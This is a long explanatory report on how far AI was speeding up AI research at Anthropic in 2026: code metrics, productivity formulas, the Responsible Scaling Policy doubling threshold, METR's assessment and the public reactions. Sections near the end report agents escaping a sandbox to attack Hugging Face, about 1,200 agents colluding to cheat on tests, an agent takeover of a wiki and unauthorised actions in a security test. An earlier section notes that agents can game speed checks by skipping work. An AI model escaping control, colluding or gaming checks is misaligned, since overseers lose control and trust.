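Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work in parallel and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models. The result is strong evidence that agents can search for a solution once somebody has defined success, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a worthwhile research question.

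### What an overnight task looks like

The same pattern makes it possible to leave agents working overnight. Suppose an engineer wants the training program from Anthropic's speed test to run faster by morning. The night might go like this:

1. Before leaving, she writes down the goal, the checks that the program must still pass, a limit on spending, and which files and machines the agents may use.
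2. A lead agent runs the program, finds the slowest parts and assigns each to another agent.
3. Each agent changes its part, runs the checks and times the result. It keeps changes that help and records those that don't.
4. The lead agent combines the successful changes and tests them again, because two changes that work separately may fail together.
5. In the morning the engineer reads a summary, inspects anything suspicious and decides whether to merge the new version.

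If each attempt takes 20 minutes, one agent can make 30 attempts in a ten-hour night, and eight agents can make 240. A person making those 240 attempts one after another would need two working weeks. Most of the engineer's judgment goes into the first step and the last. An agent can make a program faster by leaving out part of its work, and if the checks do not cover that part, the result will look like a success.

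Real tasks are often open-ended. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally have expected two or three days. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on such tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. That rise of about 50 points is large, though the exact percentages deserve some caution because another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

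In August 2025, staff at Anthropic reported that they mostly used Claude to fix errors and to understand existing code. A year later, about 30,000 agents were at work on the company's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by Utah's KSL. No staff could watch that many agents, day or night, so software screens each action before the agent carries it out. The software made more than a billion such decisions that August and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month.

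### Why eight times the code means much less than eight times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked what the eightfold rise in code implied for research. Kwa (2026) begins with a standard economic formula for producing something from two ingredients,

Y = Cᵝ × N¹⁻ᵝ

where Y is a researcher's useful output, C is the amount of code, N is everything else, such as thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues, and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. If code grows by a factor M and nothing else changes, useful output grows by

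U = Mᵝ

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, so β = 0.5. With eight times as much code (M = 8), output rises by a factor of U = √8, or about 2.8. Each doubling of the code raises output by only about 41%, because the researcher's ideas and understanding don't increase too.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work moderately well, so Kwa also tries other assumptions by varying σ (sigma), a number that is low if more code is of little use without more of everything else and high if code can easily replace other work.

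| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The final column hardly changes because, when M is close to 8, the differences in coding time and in the speedup required nearly cancel. If code can't replace other work, researchers will spend less time on it, so only an enormous speedup could still yield eight times as much. A smaller speedup is enough if code can replace other work, because researchers will then spend most of the day coding.

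The calculation also reveals a faulty assumption in the arithmetic used against chat assistants, which was that every piece of code needs its usual amount of other work. If that were true and coding were half the job, even instant code would let a researcher finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code in total. For code to rise eightfold, researchers must have changed what they do, perhaps by running experiments that used to be too tedious to program.

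The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as before. AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, among the ten developers who could be compared, allowing AI made code changes an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as long. Dividing the eightfold rise by the middle estimate of 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, and Kwa's more detailed version then gives a gain of roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a web page for viewing one experiment, and some may code more because it has become fun.

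Kwa replies that longer code cannot explain most of the recent growth. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the amount per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. Length could explain this only if newer models were much wordier than older ones, and Kwa has heard that they are not. His best guess for researchers is a gain of about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree, and modest changes to the assumptions can bring the figure below 2. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were nearly worthless, the real increase in code would be 2.7 times and the gain only 1.6 times.

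A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Kwa estimates AI R&D acceleration, or how many times faster the research moves because AI helps, as

A = U⁰·⁵⁵

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive, research moves about 1.8 times as fast. Other estimates are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to become about five times faster to double overall progress, whereas Anthropic's estimate implied roughly forty times. If the same kind of formula holds, eight times the code would make research about 1.6 times as fast by Redwood's guess and 1.2 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate. The choice of estimate matters because Anthropic had made a doubling of the pace of progress a condition in its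 safety policy.

The amount of code then jumped again. Anthropic's October filing put daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If this figure counts code the same way as the earlier one, Kwa's formulas give a gain of 6.7 for researchers and an acceleration of 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The acceleration of 2.8 is close to the top of that range. The most likely reason is that much of the additional code was worth little, as Kwa's critics had objected in July.

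### How much of the work Claude led

The share of work that AI leads is closer to what people mean by self-improvement than the number of lines of code it writes. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of that share. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, or 1% in March by KSL's account. The scale came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, but Anthropic's own models did the rating. KSL reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

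These numbers describe the same company within a few weeks of each other. If self-improvement began when AI wrote most of the code, Anthropic crossed the threshold in 2025. If the measure is how much of the work AI leads, the share has risen quickly but is still below half. Anthropic's own definition requires full autonomy, and by that definition the count is still zero. But the rise to 26% took no more than six months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's role grew in steps too small to notice.

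In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

Anthropic tested whether Claude was improving at smaller decisions of this sort. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview, five months later. The test favours Claude, because Anthropic had picked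 moments where the researcher chose badly. On 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

People also have to check the results, and by June human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer was reading every proposed change before it could be merged. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. In Burtsev's model, faster review raises the fraction of AI's work that survives into the next system, so handing review to Claude removes one limit on self-improvement. Handing over review also leaves people with less first-hand knowledge of what they have built. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything works, it feels as if "nothing I do matters", and on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been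 up to anymore".

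## A numerical tripwire and the dispute over when it was crossed

A written threshold ought to solve the paradox of the heap. If a farmer and a buyer agree beforehand that 10,000 grains make a heap, they can add grains one at a time without arguing about when the pile becomes one. A numerical tripwire for AI would work the same way, even if the step that crossed it was small.

Since at least March 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, has treated an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning. On 5 November 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic might already have met this condition in July. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not meet it. The next day, the company declared that it had met the condition.

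### What has to double

From March 2025, the policy had two thresholds for AI research: the ability to fully automate entry-level research and, above that, a dramatic acceleration of progress, defined as twice the average pace of 2018 to 2024. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy but kept the doubling of pace, describing it as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

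The doubling refers to the speed of progress. If an index of AI capability used to rise by 10 points a year, the threshold is a rise of 20 points a year, whatever the index's level.

Readers pointed out that the February wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the capabilities of AI as a whole. The median researcher in Anthropic's March poll had already estimated a fourfold gain in output, so if the condition had been about researchers' productivity, the company would have been well past it by its staff's estimates.

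Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how far apart the two meanings are. AI capability grows partly because developers use more computing power for training and partly because they find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms supplied a fraction s of the old growth, and computing power keeps growing as before. To double the total, algorithms must then improve

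1 + 1/s

times as fast. If s is one half, the answer is 3, and if s is two thirds, it is 2.5. Cotra also puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times. She compares this to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Her estimate lies between Redwood Research's guess of 5 times and the 40 times that Anthropic's own estimate implied.

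The current version of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two conditions in Cotra's paraphrase. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the increase plausibly comes from AI automating the research rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

This baseline can be harder to double than the one in the February wording. Suppose capability rose by an average of 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, but by 12 a year during the fastest stretch before AI did much of the research. Doubling the average would require 16 points a year, while doubling the fastest rate would require 24. AI progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three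 of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### February: a survey of sixteen people

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees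 had put the chance at 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

Five of the sixteen did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted the five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It added that the survey opened with a statement to staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out.

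METR's broader objection was that the survey asked about the wrong thing. Progress could become much faster without full automation, for example if an AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. A condition based on speed covers this case, unlike one based on replacing people.

METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. But an outside group had to supply much of the evidence that the model had not crossed the company's tripwire.

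### August: just under two

Anthropic's next risk report, published in mid-August, covered the period up to 15 July. The company wrote publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's reason for choosing a factor of two. The company is concerned about a feedback loop in which one year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power. Doubling the pace falls far short of that, and Anthropic called it "a potential early warning". A company could therefore cross the threshold while its current models posed little danger.

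The report also described an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was better than Anthropic's public models at one part of research, finding the underlying cause of a problem. Anthropic tested the models on problems its staff had already solved, leaving out those that Claude Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos Preview found the cause in 54.8% of cases and Model 2 in 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would keep the model for internal use and was not slowing development broadly.

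METR had also read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

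This sort of statement is tempting when there is a threshold, because a company can accurately report that 1.97 is below 2, even though an engineer would call them the same measurement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but still thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

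### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a longer assessment the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

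The team worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR fitted one trend to models from March 2024 to October 2025 and another to later ones, then compared how steeply they rose:

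A = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimated that A was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A would have that value if, for example, the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 19.

The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the way METR combined the benchmarks. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, most of which fitted the data about equally well. From all the evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

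Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress then returned to its old pace. A single jump would not mean that research had become permanently faster. But the unreleased models that came later fit a steeper trend better. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, with one system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) giving at least 1.5 and another about 1.7.

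When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 overstates the company's speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. The 1.4 figure is therefore a serious reason to doubt that the pace had doubled, but it does not show that Anthropic had failed to speed up.

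METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably been important in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

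That estimate matters because the August report described the threshold as a doubling "attributable to automation of AI R&D". If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. For AI alone to double the pace, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times that level. On this strict reading, Anthropic had probably not met the condition by October, even if the overall pace had doubled.

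Staff gave a much higher estimate of AI's help in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls' average is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, since Cotra estimates that such a doubling would require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted heavily. Its reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

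Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as AI development at Anthropic moving about twice as fast as a year before.

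### Four answers in one week

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the July policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Her reading depends on how little the policy requires. Anthropic only has to observe or expect a doubling of the pace, not prove it, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR's central estimates meet both conditions if "about twice" is close enough to twice. Readers who think the whole confidence interval must be above two, or that AI alone must account for the doubling, will disagree.

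*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the securities filing that the company had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not on its observations of current ones.

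Zinner notes that both documents can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. This is still awkward for a tripwire, because the threshold concerns the speed of a whole research programme, which isn't a property of any one model, yet Anthropic also assesses it one model at a time.

| Had Anthropic met the threshold? | Who thought so | Basis |
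|---|---|---|
| Plausibly, by 15 July 2026 | METR | Private and public versions of the August report, with internal data |
| Yes, by early November | Cotra | METR's assessment and the July policy |
| Yes, declared on 10 November | Anthropic | Expected progress |
| No, as of 9 November | Anthropic | Mythos 5.2 alone |

Including expectations in the condition makes sense if the purpose is to prepare, because a company that waited for two years of unambiguous data would declare the doubling long after it happened. But the declaration is then a forecast. Anthropic can choose when it is confident enough to make one, and outsiders without its data have little to compare it with.

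### How measurement error creates a ten-month gap

METR and Anthropic disagreed over a few hundredths in August, and in November the best estimate was still just under two. This would happen with almost any steadily growing quantity that people measure imprecisely.

Suppose the speed-up from AI grows by 5% a month, and each estimate is accurate to within 25%, so that an estimate of m means a true value between 0.75m and 1.25m. While m is below 1.6, even the highest possible value is below 2, and everyone can agree that the company has not crossed the threshold. Once m is above about 2.67, even the lowest possible value is above 2. Between those points nobody can say. The time it takes to get from one to the other is

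T = ln(2.67 / 1.6) / ln(1.05) ≈ 10.5 months

If the possible error is e and monthly growth is g, the general formula is

T = ln[(1 + e) / (1 − e)] / ln(1 + g)

The threshold itself does not appear in it. Moving the line from 2 to 3 would delay the argument without making it any shorter.

| Possible error | Months in doubt, growing 5% a month | Months in doubt, growing 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 2.1 |
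| 25% | 10.5 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 8.9 |

METR's interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is slightly wider than a 25% error in each direction, and at the slower rate it would leave almost 13 months of doubt about whether the tripwire had been crossed. If the estimate was 1.9 in October 2026 and the error was 25%, the period of doubt began around July and would last until about May 2027. By then, research that used to take a year would take four and a half months.

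The reporting delay is also long enough to change the answer. Anthropic's August report described mid-July and appeared a month later. If a speed-up of 1.97 grew by 5% a month, it would pass 2 in about nine days and reach 2.07 by the time the report appeared. The 5% rate is illustrative, but with any steady growth, "not yet" would soon be out of date.

Better measurement would shorten the gap, and so would a rule for handling uncertainty. A company could commit to acting when the top of the range reaches two, when the best estimate does, or when the bottom does. In METR's figures, the top was well above two, the best estimate just below it, and the bottom far below it, so only the first rule would have been triggered. Acting on the top of the range would bring false alarms, which are expensive for a company and may lead people to ignore the next warning. If the company waited for the bottom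 to reach two, research would probably have been moving more than twice as fast for months before anyone responded. The policy's conditions, as Cotra paraphrases them, don't specify which of the three to use.

Even if nobody had grown used to the change, careful people with the same data could have disagreed until well into 2027. Gradual growth prolongs the disagreement by making it harder to measure when the threshold was crossed. If the speed-up had jumped from 1.2 to 4 in one month, the same instruments would have been enough to settle the matter at once.

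### The conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

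OpenAI's High level measures how much a model helps researchers, a standard Anthropic decided not to use in April 2026. The Critical level would be reached much later than Anthropic's threshold. A speed-up growing 5% a month would take about 19 months to go from twofold to fivefold, and OpenAI would then have to sustain it for several more months. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it did not class the model as High for self-improvement, although it called the model instrumental in creating itself. The company announced its automated research intern that September. It is a matter of judgement whether a system that does a few days of a skilled researcher's work is equivalent to a mid-career engineer.

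The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework includes one level at which AI has substantially accelerated AI development compared with historical rates, and another at which a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither. The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially", so the problem of the heap applies again. A company that judged each model against the last could keep answering "not substantially yet" for a long time.

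Anthropic's condition is the easiest of these to argue about because it is the most exact. The other two companies could have gone through a similar acceleration without giving outsiders a figure to dispute.

### What the tripwire achieved

Anthropic's tripwire produced a public, dated declaration, which nothing else in the history of AI-written code had done. The company never announced the day AI began to write half of its code, but on 10 November 2026 it stated in a document for investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Readers could understand this statement without agreeing on what self-improvement means.

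The number also made it possible for people who followed AI research professionally to see that they had underestimated its pace. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The threshold also gave METR a specific claim to test, and testing it revealed the difference between the public and private versions of the August report.

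The policy is weaker on what happens after models cross the threshold. Mowshowitz lists four measures that Anthropic planned to complete by then: ambitious security research, logging and AI review of all critical development work, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. All four may be useful, but none limits how fast the company develops its models. In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing them and that they would be insufficient anyway. The policy allows Anthropic to pause development but doesn't require it to.

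Mowshowitz also doubts that companies will keep such commitments when they become inconvenient. He expects a laboratory that crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the line or find another reason to ignore it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and one revision spelled out what had to double. That revision was a reasonable clarification, and in November the company declared the threshold met, although it could have kept arguing about hundredths. This counts against the most cynical view of voluntary tripwires.

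Anthropic's policy assigned tasks only to Anthropic. No other company, regulator or legislature had agreed beforehand to act when the number reached two, so commentators could only propose responses afterwards, such as a congressional subpoena for the redacted evidence.

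## Public and official reactions, June to December 2026

Different groups became alarmed at different times in the second half of 2026, and few people cited the amount of code AI was writing as their reason.

| Date | Reaction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic asks for the option to slow AI development | Its own figures on AI's part in its work, and a forecast |
| 28 July | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace automated AI research | A forecast that AI companies could be close to automating research |
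| Late August | Commentators say they have changed their minds about the danger | A security incident |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence | Several security incidents |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown | Faster progress since the summer, and a security incident |
| November | Forecasters expect automated AI research sooner | METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up |

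### June: a new phrase and an old suspicion

Anthropic's June essay gave figures on Claude's work and proposed creating a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, so that society and safety research could keep up. The proposal had few details, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic offered arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and thought the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed down.

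The phrase "recursive self-improvement" caught on at once. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it erupted on social media after the essay. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of self-improvement in current systems, and the Japanese organisation Sakana AI launched a research group called the RSI Lab. By 7 August, Time magazine had covered the subject in Booth's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026). But the companies used the phrase differently, so people new to it would not have learned from them whether to worry yet. Anthropic's definition required full autonomy, so by its account self-improvement had not begun, while OpenAI already saw the start of it.

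Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern. He took the increase in AI-written code as a sign that the technology was helpful, and did not regard it as "a great leap". His reply fits the gradualness explanation best of all the critics' replies, because he saw continuing progress and was not worried. Others had different objections. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thought that shortages of data and computing power stood in the way, and several observers pointed out that an agent that carries out an engineer's requests is far from one that runs the whole research effort.

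Critics also suspected Anthropic's motives. The essay appeared days after the company confidentially filed for an initial public offering, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. A warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the "hype train". The business professor Ethan Mollick also saw some marketing in the essay, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

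The timing was a good reason to check Anthropic's figures, though it does not make them wrong. In November, METR's assessment supported the company's claim that AI was speeding up its research. But in June no outsider could have made that check, so readers who distrusted the company had little reason to be alarmed by its figures.

### July and August: agents break into real systems

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR and Redwood Research investigated and published their report in late August.

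In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes finding about 1,200 agents that had formed large teams to cheat on their tests, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them worked together on the attack. Ajeya Cotra had initially assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. She called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

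In September, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody 2026) listed three major incidents, including unauthorised actions by agents during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute and the takeover of an old German-language wiki by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had milder incidents of its own. Moody disliked the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other problems, such as delayed disclosure. OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki for months before the public did, so the takeover could not have caused public alarm during that time. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton 2026) pointed out that no rule had required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about the July attack.

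The attack changed some people's minds. The economist Joshua Gans had been optimistic about AI and had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing its development. On 30 August he publicly changed his position, writing in *It's worse* that the evidence had arrived "much faster than I imagined" (Gans, 2026).

In *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months*, a programmer with more than 40 years' experience gave two reasons for the change. The attack had left them "visibly shaken", and AI coding had improved more than they had thought likely a year earlier. They had built four polished apps without writing any of the code. At the end of the post, they decided to start signing up for protests. Of the people who described a change of mind that summer, this programmer relied most directly on personal experience of AI coding, but they might have written nothing without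 the attack.

These few people chose to write about their reactions, so their accounts cannot show how common such a change was. They do show that an event could change people's reactions when the share of code written by AI had not, even though this event injured nobody and did little economic damage. It had a date and a victim and resembled a familiar story, which may have helped. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN, some people were calling the day of the attack "Skynet Day", after the AI in the *Terminator* films. Gans reports that OpenAI paused training on its latest models. No laboratory had announced a pause when AI began to write most of its code.

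But the attack was evidence about how well people could control AI agents. The agents were trying to cheat on tests, not to build a better AI, so people could be frightened by the attack without having a view on self-improvement.

### The employees' statement

The July statement by AI company employees was about self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. Its argument is short:

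1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Progress might then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.
3. Companies and countries are under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.
4. The world lacks the tools to slow them all down together.

The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

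ABC7 connected the statement to the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had disclosed the attack only the week before. That news may well have helped to attract signatures, but the signatories did not mention Hugging Face and gave a forecast about automated research as their reason. ABC7's headline also went further than the statement. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and an employee could agree with that while believing that nobody needed to slow down yet.

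The signatories included Mark Chen, the lead author of the 2021 paper that introduced Codex and by then OpenAI's chief research officer. His co-authors Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan also signed. Their paper had touched on faster AI development, the subject of the public statement, only in an appendix.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the laboratory Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky had said that the purpose of a fire alarm is to create common knowledge. Before the statement, a worried engineer at Google could not be sure that senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta felt the same way, but now their names were public. Within the laboratories, this was probably the closest thing to an alarm moment in 2026. The common knowledge it created was fairly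 weak, however, because the signatories had agreed only that AI might be near a danger point, not that it had reached one.

Some signatories who had followed AI closely commented that its progress still surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI could do and found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google, wrote that progress had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. People who had grown used to the pace would have had less reason to sign or comment, so these comments don't show how widespread the surprise was.

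OpenAI and Anthropic quickly welcomed the idea of pacing development, while Meta declined to comment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview on the day of the statement that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". According to another ABC7 headline from around the same time, he claimed that the "singularity", the point where AI progress runs away from human control or understanding, had arrived and was "awesome for the world".

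### September: Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety concerns. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared doing such research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

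Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face attack also worried him. The two concerns were separate, but faster progress made the second worse, because a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities would exist sooner and could do far more damage. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported only the six-month figure.

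Four weeks earlier, Anthropic's risk report had estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, and therefore below the company's threshold. The essay's phrase "drastically faster" is consistent with that estimate, but it would have given readers a very different impression than the report did.

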